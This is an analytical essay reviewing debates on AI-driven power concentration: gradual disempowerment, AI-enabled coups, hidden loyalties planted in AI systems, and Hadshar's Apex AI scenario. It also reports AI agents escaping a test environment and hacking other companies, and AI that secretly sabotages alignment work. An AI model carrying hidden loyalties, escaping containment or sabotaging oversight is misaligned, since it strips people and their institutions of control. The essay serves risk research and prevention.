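Kulveit thinks this relies too heavily on economics, which usually treats people's preferences as given. Culture forms those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what people will want next. For example, he says anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often shape right-wing American discussion on Twitter. Their owners have almost no economic power, yet he thinks they influence the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

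Davidson replied that people will own the AI systems that make culture, and that ideas that harm a powerful person tend to reduce that person's power. But ownership may not help much, since people already own clickbait businesses. The shareholders of a company that runs social media bots will want whatever gets the most clicks, including posts they would not want their own children to read.

A reader of the exchange brought up the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though he attacked the social order it lived by. The reader suspected that the court would have preferred an equally witty writer who flattered the aristocracy, but none was available. AI could supply that kind of alternative. Even if groups that favour human control funded only 1% of AI-generated content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could then choose the message they preferred.

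This helps only if people prefer content that is good for them. They may not, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to disempower them. But rating a chat is very different from giving up control of a country, and neither side has better evidence about how culture would change.

### Would leaders let themselves lose power?

Davidson's best argument is that, if alignment works, it is hard to see how the presidents of the US and China and the heads of AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost power. Each could have a truthful AI adviser far more capable than any human. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps several dozen people control the most important decisions. Because they are few and deal with one another repeatedly, each can punish the others for breaking a deal. At worst, they could retreat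 to bunkers while their AI delegates compete, then collect what the delegates had won.

Kulveit doubts that several dozen people really control these institutions. He thinks the head of a state or a large company often serves the institution more than they direct it. He expects government AI systems to be loyal to the government as an institution, which would leave officials to rubber-stamp decisions. Making the systems loyal to the president personally instead would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both citizens and the rest of the state would fight it. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see their loss of control coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

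Kulveit also uses the British monarchy as an example, since people still do many things in the king's name that the king doesn't decide. One reader objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each defied Parliament, and the American colonies won their independence in a war. In the reader's account, British kings peacefully gave up most of their remaining power only after Louis XVI was executed in France. The reader thought the equivalent would be AI systems violently seizing some countries and the others then surrendering peacefully. I think this objection succeeds, at least against the monarchy as an example of a smooth and unnoticed loss of power.

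Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. Another of the paper's authors imagines a ruler who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Once some rulers accept such deals, others may have to follow to keep up. Leaders who want to cooperate must also agree on how to divide the gains, and there may be no obviously fair way. Davidson suspects that the story of the ruler's deal assumes misaligned AI without saying so, because a ruler with aligned AI could hand over to a system that continues to serve his interests. The author denies this, arguing that people already trade their long-term interests for short-term gain and that more powerful tools would let them do so on a larger scale.

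Good advice might not be enough either, because leaders today often choose bad advisers. In a related discussion, a defender of the paper imagined asking an AI whether society was heading for gradual disempowerment. The AI politely confirmed that it was and said the government needed massive reform. But it couldn't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, so it offered mental health advice instead.

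One of the paper's authors thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. If several neighbouring states in an arms race each got a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to make threats they cannot take back. The author admits not knowing which. Nobody has observed such negotiations, so Davidson's confidence in elite coordination is also a guess, though a reasonable one because few people are involved.

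Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the slow scenario. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs, and people gradually come to accept AI pursuing its own goals. Most customers prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and they dismiss rigorous studies of the problem as personal attacks. Countries can't make binding deals because they can't verify each other's AI. For example, an American AI would have to inspect a Chinese AI's code and training data before trusting its promises, but China won't open them to an American AI that it hasn't inspected.

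He found this more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought the slow scenario unlikely, partly because he expects fewer people to hold power. That concentration of power worries him most, but he thinks it would also make coordinating to stop the slow scenario easier.

### How good does alignment have to be?

Kulveit complained that the two sides mean different things by "solving alignment". In the weaker sense, an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI. In the much stronger sense, AI would do what humanity as a whole would want after thinking everything through. He agrees that this would solve gradual disempowerment.

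Davidson says that even the weaker kind would leave him much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. One reader thought this comparison unfair, because AI that behaves so well presumably wouldn't seek power either. The objection is right, since good alignment reduces both risks and a fair comparison has to assume the same degree of it for each. Good alignment does much less to prevent coups, though, because an AI that faithfully obeys its developer will also obey a developer who wants to seize power.

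Davidson also argues that mediocre alignment is unlikely to last. Suppose companies assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems are good enough to make progress, they will produce better-aligned successors, which will make faster progress. If they are so badly misaligned that they secretly sabotage the work, people face the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Gradual disempowerment requires alignment to stay between these two levels for years.

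He can think of ways it might. Human wishes may be hard to specify, alignment may get harder as AI grows more capable, or companies may not bother to sell truthful systems because customers prefer flattery. The last seems most likely to me, since it requires no technical failure.

### The two-team example

In another discussion of the paper, a defender of its argument proposed a simple model. Two teams of people and AI systems compete for a week, and the team that is more powerful at the end survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that are sure to keep its humans in charge. The defender expects team A to win, with its humans no longer in control. In this model, people who insist on control lose to people who don't, even if everyone would have preferred to keep it.

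A critic asked why only one team can survive, and suggested looking instead at how much power B loses relative to A and whether the loss continues. The critic then changed the setup by making the teams two AI companies. A wants only for its AI systems and their successors to have power, while B wants its own people to control as many resources as possible. B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

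If someone has already solved alignment, B is at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can seek power exactly as A's does, as long as it spends a tiny fraction of its resources keeping the humans alive and lets them decide how to use the rest in the long run. B therefore wins almost half the time.

If nobody has solved alignment, B has to spend time on it. Suppose it pauses for one month, and the pause gives it an even chance of success. B now stays ahead only if it started with a lead of more than one month, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of both winning and keeping control is

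2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

This is 1/6, a third of the original 1/2. In the other 5/6 of cases, no humans end up in control. A wins the race in 4/6 of all cases, and in the remaining 1/6 B wins but has failed to align its AI.

The defender sees this result as another case of competition putting those who are careful at a disadvantage. The critic agrees that the outcome is bad but blames it on B's failure to align its AI and on A's indifference to human control. If A's people did care, the teams could at least try to agree on a joint pause. The critic sees the example as an ordinary alignment failure and thinks a society that prevented such failures would have little left to fear from gradual disempowerment.

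The critic thought the main disagreement was about whether B has to spend extra time on safety once or repeatedly. In the example, B spends one month. If that month produces AI systems that help to align their own successors, B can then keep pace with A. But if every new generation requires another month, B would lose even a three-month lead after three generations, and competition would keep selecting against careful teams for as long as it lasted.

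The defender gave reasons to expect that staying safe would remain a competitive disadvantage. Checking that an AI system is safe may continue to take substantial time and resources even if the system is safe, and a team that skips the check will move faster. An obedient AI could also offer to build a successor that will help its owners win but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. Many owners would accept. If they accepted seven such offers in a row and the risks were independent, the chance that the last system was still aligned would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The critic accepts that values could drift if staying safe were a large and lasting disadvantage, but wouldn't call the result gradual disempowerment, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

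Another participant in the discussion doubted that supporting humans would cost as little as the critic assumed. In their example, one company spends $5,000 a month on one human employee and another $5,000 on five AI workers, while a rival spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors will choose the rival, they argued. The critic replied that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of world GDP today and would cost an even smaller share of a much larger economy. People might lose their jobs, but a few humans could stay in control and support the rest at little cost. The critic didn't think this should reassure the typical person.

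The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows what safety will cost, but the example shows that someone would need to measure how that cost changes with each generation of AI. If it falls, the critic is probably right that people can simply pay it. If it stays the same or rises, slow loss of control becomes much harder to avoid, whether or not anyone is plotting a coup.

### How AI could make coups easier

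A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow him, and some may refuse or warn the president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without such support, including in an established democracy. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use it.

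The post announcing *AI-enabled coups* (2025) calls the risk of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. The main difference between the two threats is that in a takeover a misaligned AI seizes power for itself, while in a coup AI seizes power for the people who control it. The post adds that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

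Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. Competition between countries could push armies to deploy autonomous weapons without proper safeguards, and a powerful head of state could demand that the weapons put his orders above the law. AI workers could also keep the country running through a general strike. After the coup, the new ruler could replace the people who had helped him, so he would no longer need anyone's support.

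The second is hidden loyalty, the backdoor that Hadshar also describes in her 80,000 Hours profile. Since a whole AI workforce can come from a few systems, the effects of a single act of tampering could spread widely. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially if they have already replaced their staff with loyal AI, leaving no human employees to notice the tampering.

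A coup that used AI systems with hidden loyalties would be sudden, but invisible until it happened. The government might install the systems years before whoever secretly controlled them used them, and people might not discover the loyalties until then. Detection could therefore take as long as in a slow process, without the small visible changes that might have warned someone along the way. This is the best reason to think that some sudden failures are harder to correct than slow ones. It depends on whether such loyalties can stay hidden under serious testing, and Davidson and colleagues describe a future possibility, not a known case.

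The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If only a few officials or executives have it, they can use the AI's help with strategy, persuasion, weapons and hacking to gain power until they can stage a coup. Such a coup would take some preparation, so it wouldn't be purely sudden, but the group might need to hide only its own use of the system.

To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable AI with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because an audit can't prevent one if it finds a hidden loyalty only after the army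 has obeyed it. Davidson's argument about urgency is convincing here, since people can't use what they learn from the first AI-enabled coup to prevent another if the first one succeeds permanently.

### How likely is a takeover by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

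The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Someone who saw a 40% chance of both would put the risk of this kind of takeover at about 9% (0.23 × 0.4), plus any risk they saw if either assumption failed. nonplus gives wide ranges and combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the 23% is best read as one informed person's opinion.

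The figure also doesn't measure the likelihood of a *sudden* seizure of power, since an autocracy could take many years to overtake its rivals in AI while analysts publicly tracked its progress. It leaves out many slow failures too, such as a country run by 500 families or a world that no human controls. It therefore can't show whether fast or slow failures are more likely. Neither can Duvenaud's estimate of a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100, because it covers a different outcome.

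The company figure is low because a company that wants to take over must first overcome its own government, which can watch the company's power grow and is strong enough to step in. Visibility therefore offers some protection here, as Davidson hopes it will against gradual disempowerment. But the government must both see the danger and be able to act on it. Hidden loyalties could keep it from seeing the danger, and could also keep it from acting if its own AI systems came from that company. A head of government has no stronger body above him, only courts, legislators and officials who may refuse to go along. If he teams up with the leading AI company, the company also escapes the government's oversight.

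## The case that slow build-up and sudden seizure work together

Rose Hadshar co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson, but she puts less weight on coups than he does. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, she said that seizures of power might often come at the end of a long, messy process. By then, the organisation seizing power might be some new mixture of people and AI, and today's plans for protecting the US government from a coup might no longer apply.

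On this view, slow and sudden failures are often stages of one process. Stead and Hobbs also treat them together, in a framework where a lab can gain power gradually by building up a lead in AI, rapidly if its AI starts to improve itself, or instantly by hacking other people's systems. The distinction still matters for deciding when to act. Hadshar says in *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing her profile of the problem, that she doesn't know whether it is better to intervene early, when the danger looks like a gradual loss of checks, or late, when it looks like a power grab.

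### Three routes to power

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme power concentration. The first is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to take control of an existing institution. She includes hacking as well as the coups that she and Davidson describe, because a country with far better cyberattack capabilities could disable or take over many of another country's military AI systems at once.

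A power grab may not need much force. About 60 troops removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Hadshar cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that coups are coordination games in which most soldiers want to be on the winning side. A small group can therefore succeed by convincing the rest of the army that it has already won.

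The second route is economic. Because AI workers can be copied, rich people and companies could turn money into labour much faster than they can today. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of global GDP, and a company with a monopoly on AI could capture a large part of that. Governments that relied on taxes from that company would need their citizens less.

In the extreme case, one country or company "outgrows the world". Suppose a country produces half of world output and grows by 30% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. After about 20 years it produces 99%. Hadshar considers this quite speculative, because the country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and stop its technology from leaking.

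She calls the third route epistemic interference, the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. It is the least studied of the three. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar term "epistemic risks" for threats to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well.

### How each route makes the others easier

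Suppose legislators can't find out which company has the best AI or how that company uses it. They will struggle to tax or regulate the company, so it grows richer and can spend some of the money on influence. Hadshar imagines AI-run lobbying that makes each member of Congress a personal offer, including expert help with re-election. The company wins favourable laws and contracts to supply the government with AI systems, in which it can plant secret loyalties. If it uses them to seize power, it can classify whatever it likes and award itself more contracts, so the public knows even less and the company grows richer.

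The cycle can start at any stage. For example, a head of state might seize power first, then use the state's money and secrecy to build an AI lead.

The combination also makes the condition for correction, L + R < T, harder to meet. Confusion lengthens the detection lag (L), and concentrated wealth lengthens the response time (R), because the people who would have to respond may depend on the company. A sudden seizure then shortens the time that remains (T). Davidson's hope that people will learn about a slow process as it unfolds is less justified here, because a coup may end the process before they finish learning.

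### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar illustrates her argument with a fictional story that she calls very stylised. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The system helps build a better one, which builds a better one still, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Competitors, including some in China, start their own within months. The US government fears that China's industrial base will let it overtake the US, so it brings all American AI development under Project Fortress, run by a classified Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

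Two checks have already weakened. American AI companies now work together instead of competing freely, and secrecy keeps journalists and most of Congress from seeing what they do. But this is also the easiest stage to notice. Hundreds of officials and engineers would know about the reorganisation, and any of them could ask why a company with a third of the council's seats also runs its security.

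By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and makes the main decisions about military AI, infrastructure and the redistribution of income. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would wreck the economy and let China overtake the US, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger are mostly using weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models, which produce persuasive arguments that it serves the national interest.

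By this stage the presidency had stopped working as a check, and workers and taxpayers had lost much of their leverage. The president noticed the merger, and Treasury officials could see where the revenue came from. But they couldn't see that the council's AI systems, which all ran on Apex's technology, were subtly favouring Apex. Detecting the bias would have taken an AI about as advanced as Apex's own, and Paradox was the company most likely to have one.

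By 2035, the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information reaches the other members. They also filter the news, so the public sees little cause for concern. The other members are now only a formal check on the executives. They could still become suspicious, but they would have to investigate with tools the executives control.

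The executives could openly seize the council and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't bother because they already get the decisions they want. A coup would gain them little and would show soldiers, voters and foreign governments who had taken power and when. The council still has nine seats, so counting seats would show no change in power since 2029, even though important decisions now need the agreement of only two companies' executives.

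The story begins with a sudden intelligence explosion, and the slow part follows. The whole process takes six years, which is slow only compared with a coup. The least convincing part is that no foreign country exposes Apex. China's intelligence services would have their own AI and strong reasons to tell Americans what Apex was doing, and Hadshar doesn't explain why they fail to find out or why nobody believes them.

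### Why public understanding might decide the outcome

Almost everyone would lose from extreme power concentration, including most people who are powerful today. If they could see it coming and had time to act, they would presumably stop it. Hadshar therefore thinks it could succeed mainly because it happens too fast or because people don't understand what is going on. She doubts that confusion would concentrate power by itself, but it would keep people from blocking the other two routes. In her forum post, she suggests the confusion might have an "early-ish point of no return", because once people can't make sense of events, "we're probably going to lose all of the other games, too."

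Qureshi asked why rich and well-connected people wouldn't notice and resist. Hadshar answered that wars, unemployment and arguments over rights for AI systems would compete for their attention. They might also struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a deal that would permanently exclude them, and some might understand the deal and take the money anyway.

She makes the case for improving public understanding in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (2026), a note she wrote in half an hour. It draws on research into democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken democratic checks, usually by legal steps. Some leaders rely on a majority in parliament, as in Hungary, and others on a popular majority, as in Venezuela. Both kinds of majority are hard to win if voters correctly understand their own interests. Courts and legislatures also tend to resist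 more firmly when the public supports them. Better tools for journalists and lawyers alone could make a difference, so not everyone has to be well informed.

Hadshar accepts that this protection can fail. An executive may be strong enough to ignore public opinion, or may collude with powerful companies against the public, roughly as happens in the Apex story. Scholars also disagree about what would-be autocrats attack first. Some of the work she cites finds that they usually start with free expression and civil society, but other work finds that they attack the courts and the separation of powers earlier. If they often attack the courts first, public understanding is one important check among several rather than the deciding one.

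### Confusion and concealment

People can lose track of events without anyone intending it. Researchers at Forethought, where Hadshar works, describe a world that changes faster than people can follow and is full of plausible but wrong AI-generated text and fake evidence that nobody has time to check.

Deliberate interference includes automated propaganda, surveillance that frightens people into silence, and burying important facts in long technical reports. The tobacco and sugar lobbies needed willing staff to mislead the public, and those staff could refuse or leak, but AI could do the same work without them.

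Many cases will fall in between. A company might train its AI adviser partly on what raises profits, and never ask whether the advice has become biased in the company's favour. Or a government might simply understand events far better than its citizens because it can afford better AI.

A single whistleblower can end deliberate concealment if people believe her, but she can't end confusion that nobody planned, because nobody is hiding the answer. Better forecasting and fact-checking tools would help with unplanned confusion, and few people would have a reason to sabotage them. Societies also need rules to counter concealment by forcing companies and governments to disclose what their AI can do and how they use it.

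Forethought expects either kind of damage to reinforce itself, because people with poor information are bad at choosing better sources, and developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Improvements can also reinforce themselves, since good tools help people recognise and build better ones. So the researchers think public understanding could become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

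Qureshi mentioned a study from a few years ago that found most people still got their news from trusted mainstream outlets and were hard to fool. She also doubted that anyone would trust ChatGPT's opinion of its maker, OpenAI. Hadshar replied that AI may soon be people's only practical way to keep up with events. People might stop using systems that were obviously bad, so she worried more about biases too mild to put anyone off. She admitted that it could all turn out fine.

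### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons in between. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

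Power centralisation ranked fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. This was almost level with dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, which all scored 3.49. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18% if governments and companies carried on as before, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

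With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the 18% fell to 11%, a drop of about two-fifths. The figure for competition between developers fell by more than half, from about 17% to 7%. One expert attributed the smaller drop to "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone", an explanation close to Hadshar's argument.

The 18% covers more than Hadshar's scenario, because Saeri and colleagues defined the category broadly enough to include the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved a million deaths, "authoritarian lock-in", or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is about a thousandth of a year's world output. The panel was made up of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than good general forecasters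 do. On the other hand, Saeri and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to picture an attack than a gradual social change, which could have lowered the score for power centralisation. They also didn't ask the panel whether power would concentrate slowly or suddenly. The study does show that many specialists worry about the problem roughly as much as about AI-enabled weapons.

### Are these stories too long to be likely?

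Adding steps to a story makes it feel more plausible but less probable. If the Apex story depends on six independent developments, each with a 70% chance, the chance of all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Qureshi found that detailed scenarios of this kind began to sound like science fiction, and asked whether they depended on extreme assumptions about an intelligence explosion.

Hadshar replied that only some of them do. A company that secretly builds a robot army would need an enormous lead. But a head of state could fill the army with AI systems loyal to him personally even if a dozen equally advanced companies were selling them. He could do this if the country's institutions were already weak and the companies did not all agree to refuse him. She thinks slower progress might even make epistemic interference more important, because the interference would have longer to work.

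An outcome is more likely when there are several routes to it. Three independent routes with a 12% chance each would give a 32% chance that at least one succeeds. The routes aren't really independent, though, because nearly all of them depend on AI being able to replace most human workers. If the chance of that is 50%, and the 12% figures apply only in that case, the total falls to 16%.

Hadshar's claim that the routes reinforce one another also affects the first calculation. If the first of the six steps has a 70% chance, and each later step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a 41% chance. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the Apex story as a forecast, but a much weaker reason to think extreme concentration is unlikely. How much weaker depends on how much each step raises the odds of the next, which Hadshar does not estimate.

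### How countermeasures could backfire

Sharing AI more widely would make it less concentrated, but it could also give more people the means to make biological weapons. Hadshar proposes sharing the best systems widely only when that is safe, and otherwise with a few trusted bodies such as Congress and independent auditors.

Breaking up a lead could also weaken a careful developer. A company with no close rivals has less reason to cut corners on safety, just as only a team with a lead could pause without falling behind in the two-team example. Hadshar accepts this but replies that the race to become the only developer could be more dangerous than the competition it replaces, because the losers would expect to lose everything. She thinks it is unclear whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI overall. The objection also assumes that the leader is careful, which outsiders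 may be unable to check.

Some measures merely change who is likely to end up with too much power. Government supervision of AI companies makes it harder for a company executive to seize power but easier for a government official. Even audits for secret loyalties, which she supports, have this problem. A well-meaning company might have hidden a way to shut down its AI systems if a president used them for a coup, and the auditors would remove that safeguard too.

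Talking about the danger can also make it worse. Detailed accounts of how to seize power might prompt someone to try, and people who believe their rivals are planning a takeover might try to seize power first. Hadshar originally wrote her profile about coups. She broadened it partly because other dynamics had come to worry her more and because she thought a duller subject would cause fewer political fights. For now, she advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

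One reader of her forum post complained that she had left out the best option, a ban on superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. She replied that less advanced AI might already be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban might have to come quite soon and cover much more than superintelligence. She is also wary of a single national project like the Manhattan Project, especially one with only one company in it. She and her colleague Will MacAskill prefer an international body like Intelsat, which managed the global satellite network. The body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several companies, which could keep one another in check. She acknowledges that this would work only if no intelligence explosion left one company far ahead of the rest.

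## The case that societies will notice and push back

In most of these scenarios, ordinary people do very little as they lose their jobs and influence, and then they adjust. Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks this makes the slow scenarios unlikely. In an August 2026 critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit's group, he objects that both include positive feedback, which reinforces a change, but no negative feedback, which resists it. If an industry buys favourable laws and grows richer under them, for example, voters might provide negative feedback by throwing out the politicians responsible.

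The complaint is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh describes societies partly recovering after each shock, and Kulveit's group proposes taxes and oversight rules. But neither writes much about unions, political movements or angry crowds. Jedlička blames technological determinism and prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

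### How public reaction could change the path

People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have similar effects, so that what the public thinks caused a round of layoffs matters more than the true cause. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says companies have found it convenient to blame AI for layoffs. In every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure. People may therefore start to resist AI before it has taken much from them. The detection lag would then be negative, and a mistaken alarm might even do some good.

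Alarm has often turned into organised resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effect was often short-lived. The Luddites lost even though they noticed the threat almost at once. But Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may be better able to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

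Resistance also leads others to organise against it. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, workers' movements used his theory to organise, and conservatives and fascists organised against them. Jedlička can imagine a similar split over AI, in which "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the industry, would defend it against people who had lost work or independence to it.

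Some early choices become very hard to reverse, which social scientists call path dependence. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart the rails should be. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models, to have similarly lasting effects. Path dependence could support either side of the debate, because a law requiring human judges might last for a century, and so might a court system that has stopped training them.

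Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both its companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way. If people in one country lost influence first, other countries could learn from it. But the Party's control over China's AI companies is itself a concentration of power, so differences between countries protect people better against a uniform loss of control than against a dictator in one country.

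People may grow attached to AI. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children took only days to bond with robots that could not speak but offered warmth and touch. The children turned to the robots for security while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might later defend AI against restrictions. Others might turn against AI, because people who feel their freedom is threatened often try to win it back, which psychologists call reactance. A teenager could easily rebel against an AI carer that watches her and tells her what to do.

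### The "social singularity"

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička argues that society could be transformed earlier, by people expecting such a point. He calls this a "social singularity" if people's reactions to the AI they expect are strong enough to redirect how companies develop it or governments control it. A protest march or a delayed regulation would not be enough. A forecast of superintelligence could even turn out wrong because it frightened people into preventing it.

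Jedlička thinks major conflict is likely, within countries or between them, and that it may turn violent. He notes that the printing press helped spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed. A government that crushes an uprising may emerge stronger and delay change for decades. Society could also drift for years, much as Kulveit's group describes, until a revolution that almost nobody predicted interrupts the drift. Such a revolt could also raise the risk of a coup, because it gives a would-be ruler an excuse to take emergency powers.

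The idea is also hard to test. If no great conflict has happened, one could still be coming, and Jedlička acknowledges that he has not worked out when each mechanism would decide the outcome. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth, but much less reason to think that the people who resist would win.

### Slow adoption and many defences

Narayanan gives a calmer reason to expect enough time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and they accept that its effects may be enormous.

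Their main evidence is the gap between inventing a technology and using it well. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little until they had redesigned their factories around the production line, hired differently and changed how people worked. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics.

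Mistakes slow adoption further where lives are at stake. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was flagging cases doctors already knew about. Regulators also react to visible failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, they introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

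Slow adoption lengthens T, the time left before the point of no return, which makes the condition L + R < T easier to meet. It could also lengthen the detection lag (L) if people get used to a slow loss of influence the way they get used to unusual weather. Narayanan and Kapoor take that kind of loss seriously, writing that if AI is normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and democratic backsliding matter far more than an AI takeover. Unlike Kasirzadeh, they think such harms, though very serious, are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

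Their remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting powerful AI to a few organisations so that governments can monitor them. They argue that this would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed to the same flaw, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. They would rather leave control with the people and organisations that use AI, and have several regulators instead of one. This approach responds well to the worry about concentrated power, because a would-be autocrat would have to take control of many institutions.

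Pushback also depends on many institutions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of policymaking because it has accumulated veto points and procedure for decades. They had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits. So slow adoption may give institutions more time, but they are slow to respond (R).

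By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They still expected the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace.

Narayanan says in his talk that the framework holds unless some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Narayanan would probably reply that writing code is only about a third of a software engineer's work and that the industry has barely begun to reorganise itself around AI. That reply is reasonable for jobs but weaker for power grabs, because someone planning a coup, like the attackers Kapoor and Narayanan describe,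 wouldn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

### What people reacted to in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August.

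Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown. The timing suggests a reaction to the hack, but their subject was a gradual trend, the growing role of AI in building AI. In early June, almost eight weeks before the letter, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter was probably a response to both the hack and the trend, which the people who wrote it could see from inside the companies.

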